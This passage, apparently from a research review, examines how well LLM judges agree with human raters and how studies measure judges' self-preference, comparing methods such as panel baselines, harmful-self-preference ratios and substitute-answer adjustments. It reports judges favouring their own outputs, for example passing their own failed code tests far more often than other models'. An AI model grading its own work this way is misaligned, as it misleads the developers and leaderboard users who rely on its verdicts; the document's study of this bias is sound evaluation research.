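The most extensive evidence on a specialist field comes from medicine. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies published up to February 2026. Ten studies reported a kappa between an LLM judge and human experts, with a median of 0.78 and a range of 0.59 to 0.88. Thirteen reported percent agreement, with a median of 83%.

These medians may overstate agreement because they come from only ten of 134 studies, and researchers whose judge did badly had less reason to report a kappa. A median of 0.78 is also hard to interpret without knowing how well the doctors in each study agreed with one another.

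Agreement also depends heavily on the material being labelled. In one of the studies, Claude Opus 4.6 checked whether medical concepts were valid, and its kappa with human annotators was 0.78, but it was only 0.24 on concepts that the researchers had perturbed. A test on ordinary material alone would have made the judge look reliable.

In another study from the review, the same judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. The first standard is much easier to meet, because if two doctors disagree about a yes-or-no question, any answer the judge gives will match one of them.

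The NormasTCU results are worse, mainly because the models were more lenient than the auditors. The four auditors marked between 57% and 67% of the documents as irrelevant, while GPT-5 mini marked only about a quarter. GPT-5 mini agreed on about half of the 360 documents that all their human raters had called irrelevant, and DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed on about three quarters. The auditors had helped curate the collection and knew its contents, whereas the models saw only a query and the text of one document. A document that mentions the right topic can look relevant to a rater who doesn't know that a better one exists.

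The models' labels were still useful for ranking search systems. Fernandes and colleagues used them to rank 15 systems and compared the results with the ranking based on the auditors' labels. Kendall's tau between the rankings was 0.81 to 0.94 on two measures that give higher scores for placing relevant documents near the top. It was 0.77 to 0.87 on two cruder measures that depend only on which relevant documents are in the first ten results. Leniency probably harmed the rankings less than the individual labels because it raised every system's score.

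### When models agree with each other

Fernandes and colleagues ran three models with two prompts each, producing six sets of AI labels. Kappas between these sets ranged from 0.63 to 0.91, while kappas between the AI labels and the auditors ranged from 0.32 to 0.53. The 0.91 isn't surprising, because both sets of labels came from GPT-5 mini. But even the lowest agreement between two sets of AI labels was higher than the highest agreement between a model and an auditor.

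Baumartz and colleagues describe two studies of student answers. In one, 11 models agreed with each other more than the human raters did. In the other, four models agreed moderately with people and much more with each other. The models in these studies evidently shared something that the people did not, and in NormasTCU at least part of it was leniency.

Models do not always agree with each other, however. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results*, had three models judge whether a medical chatbot's answers advised patients to manage their symptoms at home, see a doctor or get tests. The average kappa between the judges was only 0.118. Much of the disagreement came from one model, based on Llama 3, which labelled nearly every answer as advising patients both to stay at home and to see a doctor.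 The other two, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2, had a kappa of 0.48 on whether an answer advised home care.

The disagreement affected the conclusions. According to OLMo 2's labels, a chatbot recommended a doctor more often to patients who left out details than to those who gave them, while Qwen2.5's labels showed the opposite. Both results were statistically significant, and human labels would be needed to tell which was right.

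These studies' results probably differ partly because the models differed in strength. The models that barely agreed were small, with between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and weak models may fail in ways that stronger ones don't. The judges in NormasTCU were more capable. Huang and colleagues found that replacing Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed their ranking of 26 models.

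When there are no human labels, disagreement between AI judges is more informative than agreement. If two judges disagree, at least one is wrong or the question is unclear, whereas two that agree may both be right or may have made the same mistake.

### What lowers agreement

In *FrontierFinance*, the AI judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.20 with the finance experts' grades when it used a general prompt written by someone without financial expertise. A detailed rubric raised the correlation to 0.63 by supplying some of the expertise the judge lacked. Human graders using the rubric had a correlation of 0.97 with the lead expert, so the judge still applied it much less well than they did.

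A judge may also be unable to answer the question it is grading. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 cases. This fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when it first solved the problem without seeing the answers and then received its own solution as a reference.

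GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but the wrong answers it was judging misled it. Having the judge solve the problem on its own first helps prevent this. If the judge can't solve the problem, its own solution will be wrong too, so it needs a reference answer from a person or a program.

Overall agreement can hide a judge's weakness on questions it cannot answer itself. For example, a judge that can answer 80% of the questions in a test might agree with people on 95% of those but on only 60% of the rest. Its overall agreement would be 88%, even though it does not do much better than guessing on the questions it cannot answer. *No Free Labels*, a dataset for studying judges without human grounding, contains answers written by models to questions on subjects such as accounting, with each answer labelled as correct or incorrect. Researchers can use data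 like this to check a judge separately on the questions it can and cannot answer.

Size seems to matter more when the judge has no reference. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which only the largest judges aligned with people, whereas fairly small ones did in *Judge's Verdict*.

Agreement is also lower on subjective questions, because people disagree about them too. Most of the disagreement in *Beyond Social Pressure* was about whether a model had partly given in, which reasonable people can judge differently. A clearer definition might fix that, but a better judge won't. In the medical studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, judges did best on well-defined tasks with explicit rubrics. One judge agreed with experts on 89% of individual factual claims in hospital records, while another agreed on 73% of ratings of mental-health counselling.

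AI judges can match human labels less closely on one part of a labelling task than on the rest. *EVIDENT* (2026) used three judges to label 126 attempts by AI agents to complete tasks on a computer screen, and the judges' kappas with human labels were 0.82 to 0.87. The judges and the people rarely disagreed about whether an agent had completed its task, but they disagreed more often about whether it had seen evidence for its claims, particularly when that evidence was an icon, an image or the layout of the page.

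Answer order and length both used to be large sources of error. The best judges of 2026 rarely change their verdict when the answers swap places. To test the effect of length, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and padded each one by repeating the list in different words. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 9%. None of these models is in serious use today, so the figures don't show how often current judges make this mistake.

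Newer judges still sometimes confuse polish with quality. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes a program that kept claiming memory without releasing it and would eventually crash. A 2026 judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, where a human expert gave it 1, and praised its conventional style. The same judge gave 4 to a program that contained passwords and silently discarded every error, and called its error handling defensive. Wahi picked these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common such mistakes are.

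### Agreement tuned on a small sample

Developers usually adjust a judge's prompt until its labels match a set of human ones. Wahi did this for a judge of code quality, using 15 folders of code that senior engineers had scored. The judge reached 80% exact agreement with the engineers on those folders, but 51.9% on the full set of 54 with the same prompt.

The natural explanation is that the prompt had overfitted to peculiarities of the 15 folders. Chance may also have contributed. Even without any tuning, 80% agreement on 15 items (12 matches) is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 52% to 96%.

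The source of the labels also changed. Engineers scored only the first 15 folders, and a model tuned to approximate their scores labelled the other 39. If the 54 folders include the original 15, as they seem to, the judge matched only 16 of the 39 model-made labels, or 41%. Some of those labels may be wrong, so the fall from 80% to 51.9% is not purely a fall in agreement with people.

Rewording the rubric didn't help much. Over four revisions, agreement on the 54 folders stayed between 43% and 46%. It rose to 51.9%, a gain of five folders, only when Wahi had the judge write its reasons before its score. That gain is encouraging but could partly be luck.

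A larger tuning set does not guarantee good agreement on new texts either. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026), the researchers labelled 540 texts for faithfulness to their input data and used DeepSeek to tune the judge's prompt. On 108 texts kept out of the tuning, DeepSeek's agreement with their labels (weighted kappa) fell from 0.56 to 0.35, while that of another model, Kimi, stayed at 0.71. The researchers could see this difference only because they had kept those texts out, and they chose Kimi as their main judge.

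### Whether people are a good enough standard

One could object that all these comparisons treat human labels as correct when they often aren't. In NormasTCU, the auditors rating a document all gave it the same rating in only 54% of cases. In 18%, one auditor called it relevant and another irrelevant. Human raters also get tired, and Baumartz and colleagues list other known problems, such as the halo effect, where one good feature of an essay raises its marks for everything else. Like AI judges, people can be swayed by fluent writing.

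Baumartz and colleagues' own results partly support the objection. Between two and five trained raters had graded each of 631 German student answers. The researchers then replaced one human rater with a model, using the best combination of model and prompt for each grading criterion. Agreement within the group stayed the same or rose for 91 of 103 criteria. But the researchers chose from about 50 or more combinations on each task, so some of those successes may be luck.

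Human raters sometimes disagree because a query has more than one reasonable reading, not because one of them made an error. One of the Brazilian queries was "rules of procedure". The court and its training institute each have such rules, and later acts have amended both. One auditor might count all these documents as relevant and another only the court's own rules. An AI judge that picked one reading would agree less with the auditor who preferred the other.

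The best reply to the objection is that people's errors at least have different causes from the judge's. Suppose a judge mislabels 10% of yes-or-no items and a person mislabels 20%, independently of each other. They will agree on 74% of items, which makes the judge look worse than it is. If the reference labels come instead from a model that makes exactly the same mistakes as the judge, agreement will be 100% and the comparison will hide the judge's errors, however many there are.

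Taking the majority label from several people reduces independent errors. If three people each mislabel 20% of items independently, their majority is wrong on about 10%. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong on 20%. Adding judges to an AI panel likewise helps less when their errors are correlated, as they often are.

Human errors are not completely independent of a judge's. Many judges were trained on human preferences and may have picked up human weaknesses, including a preference for confident prose. Baumartz and colleagues cite a study that found substantial but different biases in people and models. Because of these differences, human labels can still expose some of a judge's mistakes.

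Human labels lose much of this value if people see the model's answer first. When a rater disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them GPT-4's reasoning. The raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. The reasoning may have included something they had missed, or it may have swayed them because it was well written. For another Brazilian legal dataset, an expert reviewed labels that a model had already assigned and agreed with all of them. The dataset's creators warned that experts in this position tend to accept any label that isn't plainly wrong.

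## Telling self-preference apart from better answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above those of others. It is hard to measure because a strong model's outputs are often better. A model that solves 80% of a set of maths problems should usually prefer its own solutions to those of a model that solves 20%. To show bias, researchers have to estimate how often the judge should have preferred its own answers, and the result depends heavily on their method.

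The methods are easier to compare with an invented example in which a judge model and a rival model each answer 1,000 maths problems. The judge then sees both answers to each problem, without the models' names, and picks one as better.

| | Problems | Judge picks its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the judge's answer is right | 500 | 480 |
| Only the rival's answer is right | 100 | 60 |
| Both are right | 300 | 150 |
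| Both are wrong | 100 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 740 |

### Raw win rates

Raw self-preference is the share of all comparisons in which the judge picks its own answer, here 740 of 1,000, or 74%. A perfect judge would have picked its own answer on the 500 problems that only it got right, and the rival's on the 100 that only the rival got right. It would have had no reason to favour either answer on the other 400, so it might have split them evenly. It would then have picked its own answer 70% of the time, so accurate judging could account for nearly all of the 74%.

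*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had 11 models judge their own answers against those of seven other models. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the open model Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer in 55% of comparisons overall. The rate was 86% against Mistral-7B, a small model, and 16% against GPT-4o, a strong one. The judge and the problems were the same each time, so the raw rate mostly reflects how good the other model was.

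Raw gaps are just as hard to interpret for newer models. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose sets of ready-made elements for a story and then rate all the sets from 1 to 7. Kimi K2.6 rated its own sets 1.09 points higher than the other models' sets, the largest gap of the ten, but nearly every other judge also put Kimi's sets among the best. Grok 4.3 rated its own sets 0.67 points lower than the others, most likely because they were worse.

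### Outside judges as a reference

One way to allow for quality is to ask other judges about the same answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used a panel of three models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They call the panel's verdicts gold judgments and subtract them from the judge's own:

DBG score = (win rate the judge gives its own answers) − (win rate the panel gives those answers)

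DBG stands for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge. In the invented example, a perfect panel would give the judge's answers a 70% win rate, so the DBG score would be 4 percentage points.

The panel can change the conclusion. Chen, Wang and colleagues paired Qwen2.5-72B with Llama-3.1-70B on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests. Qwen gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3%, Llama gave them 50.0%, and the panel gave them 54.5%. Measured against the panel, Qwen undervalued its own answers by 2.2 points and Llama overvalued its own by 4.5. Comparing the two judges directly would suggest instead that Qwen favoured its own answers.

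The theory behind the score uses the same S-shaped curve as the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, written σ. If δ is the difference in quality between the judge's answer and the rival's, and b is the judge's bias towards its own answer, the judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b). An unbiased judge would pick it with probability σ(δ). The DBG score is the average of

σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)

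This difference depends on δ as well as on b. With a bias of 1, the score is 23 points when the two answers are equally good, but only 3 points when the judge's answer is better by 3. Because the same bias adds little to the score when the judge faces a much weaker rival, DBG scores from different pairings are not directly comparable.

A bigger problem is that a high score can come from guessing as well as from bias. Suppose a weak model judges its own answers against a strong model's, and a panel gives the weak model's answers a win rate of 10%. If the weak model guesses, it will give itself a win rate of about 50%, so its DBG score will be about 40 points even if it has no preference for its own answers. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, scored 41.7 points against Llama-3.1-70B, while the 14B version scored 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models have less self-preference,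 but they would have seen the same pattern if the small ones had been guessing.

The panel can also be wrong. On 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models, it agreed with human annotators on 74, a kappa of about 0.43. Its errors largely cancelled out in the overall win rate, where it gave the larger Llama 66% and people gave it 63%. But that 3-point gap is larger than the DBG scores of several large models, so a score of 2 is weak evidence of self-preference.

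A panel of models also shares the judge's preferences. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed a 2025 experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between descriptions written by people and by the same five models. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them only 36% of the time. A study that compared only GPT-4 with people would therefore have reported a large self-preference.

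Żatuchin instead split each result into how much all judges liked the writer's text, how much the judge liked model-written text in general, and what remained when a model judged its own text. The remainder averaged 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The data therefore rule out a large self-preference effect in this task, but not a small one.

A study can also combine the human and AI references. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) measures how much more often a judge prefers a related generator's answers than human raters do, then subtracts the same excess for six control judges. If people preferred the generator's answers in 50% of comparisons, the control judges in 58% and the related judge in 63%, the self-preference would be 13 − 8, or 5 points. The subtraction removes preferences that AI judges share, and the result was still positive for most pairs of judge and generator.

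### Problems with checkable answers

Chen, Wei and colleagues avoided panels by using tasks where a program can check the answers. Besides MATH500, they used MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and MBPP+, short programming tasks with automatic tests. They kept only the problems where exactly one of the two answers was right and calculated two ratios.

The legitimate self-preference ratio is the share of the judge's votes for itself that were correct:

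legitimate = (own answer picked and right) / (own answer picked)

Harmful self-preference is how often the judge picks its own answer when only the rival's is right:

harmful = (own answer picked and wrong) / (only the rival's answer right)

In the invented example, the judge picked its own answer on 480 of the 500 problems that only it got right and on 60 of the 100 that only the rival got right. Its legitimate ratio is 480 / (480 + 60), or 89%, and its harmful self-preference is 60 / 100, or 60%. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the harmful measure to grading with rubrics.

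Qwen2.5-72B had a legitimate ratio of about 97% on MATH500, yet it chose its own answer in 86% of the cases where that answer was wrong and the rival's was right. Both figures are possible because a strong model is rarely wrong when its rival is right. Suppose a judge and its rival disagree on 310 problems, and the judge is right on 300 of them and the rival on the other 10. If the judge picks its own answer on 295 of the 300 and on 9 of the 10, about 97% of its votes for itself are correct, which is its legitimate ratio, and its harmful self-preference is 90%.

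A high legitimate ratio is therefore not evidence that the judge can recognise a good answer, because a judge that picked its own answer on all 310 problems without reading anything would also have a ratio of 97%. The same objection applies to another finding by Chen, Wei and colleagues, that models which solve more problems are also more accurate judges. The correlations are strong, between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three tasks. But every comparison includes the judge's own answer, so a strong model that always chose its own answer would also look like an accurate judge.

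The 86% also needs care because it is an average that weights all seven rivals equally. The rate was 100% against five of them, 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small. Weak rivals are seldom right where Qwen2.5-72B is wrong, so each 100% may come from only a few problems. If there had been 15 such problems against GPT-4o, 4 against Mistral-Small and 2 against each of the others, the rate across all 29 problems would have been 69%.

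The two ratios also seem to treat ties differently. Against Phi-3.5, one of the weaker rivals, Chen, Wei and colleagues report a legitimate ratio of 100% and harmful self-preference of 100%. One set of verdicts can't produce both, since a single vote for a wrong answer over a right one would bring the legitimate ratio below 100%. The harmful figure probably comes from verdicts collected without the option of a tie. If so, Qwen2.5-72B may have called some of these cases ties when that option was available, and 86% overstates how often it would actively choose its own wrong answer.

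On MATH500 and MMLU, stronger models tended to have more harmful self-preference, whereas Chen, Wang and colleagues found less bias in larger models. A formula from Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, helps to reconcile these results. If a is the share of problems on which the judge's answer is the right one, h is its harmful self-preference and c is how often it picks its own answer when that answer is right, then

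overall bias = (1 − a) × h − a × (1 − c)

The first part is the share of problems on which the judge picks its own wrong answer over a right one, and the second is the share on which it rejects its own right answer for a wrong one. In the invented example, counting only the 600 problems with one right answer, the two parts are 10% and 3.3%, so the overall bias is 6.7 points. For a stronger judge with a = 0.95, h = 0.8 and c = 0.96, they are 4.0% and 3.8%. Its overall bias is only 0.2 points, even though it still picks its own answer 80% of the time when that answer is wrong and the other is right.

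### Swapping in another model's mistake

Harmful self-preference still isn't proof that a judge favours its own work. The measure covers only problems that the judge got wrong, where its verdicts are less reliable anyway. If it guesses, it will pick its own wrong answer half the time.

How often a model wrongly prefers its own answer also depends on which model wrote the other one. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answer over a right one 21% of the time when the right answer came from GPT-4o and 100% of the time when it came from Llama-3.2-1B. A simple preference for its own text would not vary that much. The small Llama model may have explained its answers poorly even when they were right.

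Roytburg and colleagues control for both by replacing the judge's mistake with someone else's. They take a problem that the rival got right and the judge got wrong, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer. They then replace that answer with another model's wrong answer to the same problem, leave the rival's answer as it was, and record the probability again. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and if several models got the problem wrong, the researchers average over all of them. For each problem x, the difference is

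Δ(x) = s(own wrong answer, rival's answer) − s(substitute's wrong answer, rival's answer)

where s is the probability that the judge votes for the first of the two answers. The average of Δ over all such problems is the baseline-adjusted self-preference. If it is zero, the judge is as likely to accept another model's mistake as its own.

In the invented example, the judge picked its own wrong answer on 60 of 100 problems. If it picks the substitute's wrong answer on 45 of the same 100, its adjusted self-preference is 60 − 45, or 15 points. Its raw self-preference is 74% and its harmful self-preference is 60%, but only the adjusted figure compares how it treats its own work with how it treats similar work by others.

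### How much of the effect remained

Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier studies of self-preference and applied this baseline to 37,448 pairs of answers. This removed 89.6% of the measured effect on average. About half the findings remained statistically significant.

The 89.6% appears to be a plain average of the percentage reductions for 50 combinations of judge and dataset. Some reductions exceed 100% because the judge was more likely to vote for the substitute's mistake than for its own. Capping these at 100% would lower the average to about 85%, which doesn't change the conclusion much. The equal weighting of small and large judges matters more, because more of the effect remained for large judges. The table shows harmful self-preference before and after subtracting the baseline, in percentage points.

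| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.1 → −1.5 | 53.9 → 2.8 | 50.1 → −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1 → 20.0 | 62.0 → 19.3 | 25.8 → 10.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.4 → −3.8 | 65.4 → 23.3 | 38.7 → 9.0 |

Almost nothing was left for the 3B model, whereas Qwen2.5-72B kept between 31% and 40% of the effect on each task. Developers who use a model as a judge usually choose a large one, so the 89.6% is probably too reassuring for them. The evidence for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500 is thin, however, because it comes from only 20 problems. (The starting figure of 54.1% is lower than the 86% that Chen, Wei and colleagues report for the same judge partly because it averages probabilities where they counted verdicts.)

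Self-preference was clearest on MMLU, where it remained significant for 7 of the 11 judges after the adjustment, compared with 2 of 11 on MATH500. Roytburg and colleagues found this surprising because MMLU is a multiple-choice test with definite answers. They suggest that training may have led the judges to favour certain persuasive styles, which then appear in their own explanations.

How much of the apparent self-preference the baseline removes depends on the rival model. When Mistral-7B was right on MATH500 and Qwen2.5-72B was wrong, Qwen put a probability of 99.6% on its own answer. It also put almost 95% on other models' wrong answers, a difference of only 4.9 points, so nearly all of its apparent self-preference was a tendency to reject Mistral's correct answers, whoever had written the alternative. Against GPT-4o, Qwen put 41% on its own wrong answers and 18% on other models' wrong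 answers, so more than half of the effect remained.

The baseline also separates guessing from self-preference. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B voted for its own inferior answers with a probability of 49.8% and for other models' inferior answers with a probability of 50.0%. It was guessing, so its DBG score of 41.7 points was not a sign of self-preference. Anyone choosing a judge by DBG score would still have been right to avoid this model, but because it guesses, not because it favours its own answers. The 14B and 32B versions, which had looked nearly unbiased, still showed 9 and 12 points of self-preference after the comparison with the baseline.

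The adjusted results are less convincing where no program can check the answers. GPT-4's preference for its own news summaries went from 49% to −18 points on one dataset and from 47% to −23 on another. GPT-4 is unlikely to have been that biased against its own writing. For these datasets, GPT-5 labelled which summaries were inferior, and the substitutes for GPT-4 were large models such as Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3. A substitute's summary could be slightly inferior while GPT-4's was much worse, and GPT-4 would then be right to prefer the substitute's. Two wrong answers to the same maths problem are much more closely matched in quality.

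Subtracting the baseline also changes the evidence on whether reasoning reduces self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that harmful self-preference on MATH500 fell from 71% to 56% when Qwen2.5-32B wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The rate was 35% for a reasoning model built on the same base. Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent improvement after subtracting the baseline. With written reasoning, the adjusted self-preference of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 9 to 19 points on MATH500 but fell from 10 to −5 on MMLU. Reasoning may make a judge more accurate without reducing the extra credit it gives its own answers.

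### When the substitute resembles the judge

Subtracting the baseline can also remove a real preference. If a judge favours a writing style that its whole model family shares, it will also favour substitute answers from another model in that family. In the invented example, the judge picked its own wrong answer on 60 of the 100 problems and the substitute on 45, which left 15 points of self-preference. If substitutes from the same family had won on 57, only 3 points would have been left, even though the judge picked its own wrong answers just as often.

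An older experiment shows that this effect could be large. In 2024 Tan and colleagues gave four models questions with two supporting texts, one retrieved from a collection and one written by a model, and measured which text the answers followed. According to Żatuchin, the average bias towards the model-written text was 0.60 when the answering model had written it, 0.56 when another model from its family had, and 0.39 when an unrelated model had. Subtracting the same-family figure from the first leaves 0.04, while subtracting the unrelated-model figure leaves 0.20. The exact sizes mean little because the experiment covered only two families, but *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several other studies in which judges favoured their own family.

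Roytburg and colleagues accepted any model in their pool as a substitute if its answer had also lost to the same rival's answer, even if the model was related to the judge. When they repeated the analysis without models from the judge's own provider, the average remaining effect rose from about 2.0 to 2.3 points. An increase would be expected if including related models had masked some self-preference, but this one is very small.

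The check is more reassuring about the overall result than about individual judges. Many of the judges had no remaining self-preference that could have been masked, and they pull the average change towards zero. The Qwen models had the most consistent remaining preference and several related models in the pool, so a separate figure for them would be more informative than the average.

Substitutes can also share the judge's mistake. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12 and the judge answered 15. If the substitute also answered 15, the judge may accept both answers because both match its own working, and the difference between them is then close to zero. If the substitute answered 40, the judge may reject that answer and still accept its own 15. The difference is then large, but it may arise only because the judge would accept 15 from any author.

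The main analysis mixed the two kinds of substitute, although they measure different things. A substitute with the same wrong answer as the judge's own response shows whether the judge gives extra credit for its own wording or reasoning, while one with a different wrong answer also measures the judge's agreement with its own conclusion.

Roytburg and colleagues also ran a check that kept only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over the three checkable tasks, the adjusted self-preference of Qwen2.5-72B fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points. For Qwen2.5-32B it stayed at about 12 points, and for Llama-3.3-70B it rose from 4.4 to 13.5. The sign stayed the same for 8 of the 11 judges, and the other three had all started within a point of zero. So shared mistakes alone don't explain the large judges' self-preference. Some of Qwen2.5-72B's self-preference may come from agreement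 with its own conclusion, but with standard errors of about 2 points, the fall could also be chance.

The right measure depends on the decision. A developer who worries that a judge will let its own model's errors through needs the harmful rate. In the earlier tax assistant example, M would accept a wrong filing deadline from any source, so its adjusted self-preference could be zero even though it let every wrong deadline through. Someone who runs a leaderboard can use the adjusted measure to check whether the judge's own model gets an advantage over equally good competitors, provided the substitutes come from those competitors.

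### The same question for newer judges

Roytburg and colleagues tested judges from 2025 or earlier. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 620 questions that practising doctors had asked. Each model answered every question and then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. The researchers compared how different judges ranked the same answer:

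answer rank bias = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the judge that wrote the answer)

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. Moving up one place means beating one more of the seven other answers, so this bias would raise a model's win rate by about 17 percentage points. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was smaller, at 0.5 to 0.6 places.

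Random guessing can't explain this result. A judge that ranked at random would put its own answers in the middle on average, which would help models with weak answers and hurt those with strong ones, and these effects would cancel over all eight models. The comparison may slightly understate self-preference, since one of the seven other judges always came from the same family as the model that wrote the answer.

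But the medical questions had no answer key, so the study can't separate harmful self-preference from reasonable disagreement about the right answer. A model that treats one drug as the standard treatment will recommend it and, as a judge, rank answers higher for recommending it. That model may be right and the seven others wrong. Żatuchin raises the same difficulty about the experiment by Tan and colleagues, where a model's own text also repeated claims the model already treated as true.

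Chae and colleagues found no such bias on their story task. After they adjusted for the quality of each model's sets and the severity of each judge, self-preference averaged 0.18 points on the 7-point scale. It fell to zero when they also left out two judges that gave nearly every set one of two adjacent scores. The sets consisted of ready-made sentences, so a judge could not favour its own wording. The result therefore fits the idea that self-preference depends on a model's own prose or claims, though the tasks differ in many other ways. Individual judges also still varied a good deal around the average.

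The same study shows why these comparisons need to hide who wrote what. When the researchers told a judge that a set was its own selection, it gave the set an average of 4.9 points, against 4.5 when they attributed the set to another language model. It made no difference whether the label was true. Asking judges to identify their own work is also an unreliable test, because *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) found that models tend to attribute text to themselves when they rate it as better. In the medical study, however, revealing the models' names slightly reduced self-preference, by 0.09 places. Most of the bias that Ansari and colleagues measured was present even when the answers were unnamed, so the judges must have been responding to something in the answers themselves.

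## Self-preference in rubric grading, image captions and hiring

A rubric should leave a judge less room to favour its own answers, because checking whether an answer contains a comma is less subjective than picking the better of two essays. José Pombal, Ricardo Rei and André Martins tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* by having 12 models from five families answer the same prompts and then grade all the answers, including their own.

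On two of the researchers' three benchmarks, a program could check every criterion. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". The researchers also used 177 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with 5,685 tests in total. They turned each instruction and each test into a yes-or-no criterion, so for LiveCodeBench the judge had to say whether code would pass a particular test.

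### Counting the failures a judge lets through

For each judge, Pombal and colleagues took the criteria that a generator had really failed and counted how many the judge wrongly passed. They then compared the judge's own outputs with those of models from other families:

ratio = (false-positive rate on the judge's own outputs) / (average false-positive rate on unrelated models' outputs)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. A judge that is equally lenient towards all outputs also gets 1, so leniency alone isn't counted as self-preference.

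On LiveCodeBench the ratio was clearly above 1 for 8 of the 12 judges. GPT-5 had by far the highest, at about 20, even though 97% of its verdicts were correct. Only 337 of the roughly 68,000 results it graded were its own failures, so wrongly passing all of them would have lowered its accuracy by only half a percentage point.

The results on IFEval were weaker. Eleven of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were statistically significant. GPT-5 failed just 32 criteria there, so its ratio of 1.47 is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 2.5.

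### Why a large ratio can be a small difference

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge wrongly passes 4% of the criteria its own outputs fail and 0.2% of those a rival's outputs fail. The first rate is 20 times the second, but the difference is only 3.8 percentage points, and it applies only to failed criteria. If each model fails 1,000 of 10,000 criteria, the judge wrongly passes 40 of its own failures and 2 of the rival's. Its own score rises from 90% to 90.4%, and the rival's rises from 90% to 90.02%.

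An advantage of 0.4 points matters only when the models are close. If the rival had really passed 9,020 criteria, it would deserve to lead by 0.2 points, but the judge would put itself ahead by 90.40% to 90.22%. If the rival had passed 9,100, it would still come first. Ignoring any correct work that the judge rejects, the bonus a model receives is

bonus = (share of criteria it fails) × (judge's false-positive rate on those failures)

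The judge reverses the order of two models when the difference between their bonuses is larger than the true gap between them.

GPT-5's real ratio of 20 came from much higher rates than in the example. It passed itself on 128 of the 337 tests it had failed, or 38%, compared with 1.9% for unrelated models. Since it had failed only 6% of all tests, this added about 2 points to its overall score. GPT-5's true lead over the next best model was about 4 points, so it would have come first anyway. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 235B were less than 2 points apart, and a bonus of that size could have reversed their order.

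The table shows the rates behind several of the ratios that Pombal and colleagues report. The difference is in percentage points.

| Judge | Benchmark | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 36.1 |
| GPT-oss 120B | LiveCodeBench | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 16.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | LiveCodeBench | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 | 19.9 |
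| Qwen3 235B | IFEval | 80.0% | 61.7% | 1.3 | 18.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | IFEval | 98.6% | 95.8% | 1.03 | 2.8 |

Llama 4 Maverick has a much lower ratio than GPT-oss 120B but a larger difference. The ratio is almost uninformative for Gemma 3 4B because the model passed nearly every failure it graded. Even if it had passed all of its own failures, its ratio would have been only 1.04.

Accurate judges tend to get high ratios because they pass few of other models' failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 0.98 on IFEval at its default setting. When the researchers set its reasoning effort explicitly, to any of three levels, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92% and its ratio rose to about 1.6, probably because the reasoning helped it catch other models' failures more than its own. Anyone who reports such a ratio should therefore also report the two rates behind it.

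### Whether strong models make subtler mistakes

GPT-5 might mark its own faulty programs as correct because their faults are hard to spot. A strong model's program may fail only on an unusual input, rather than crashing at once as a weak model's might. Judges did make more errors on the programs where the strong models' failures were concentrated.

To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one strong model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5's ratio was then 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen3 235B. Each comparison used fewer than 250 tests, and the true ratios could be as low as 3 and 6, but GPT-5 still clearly passed more of its own failures than the other models'. The comparison is imperfect because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, one obvious and the other subtle.

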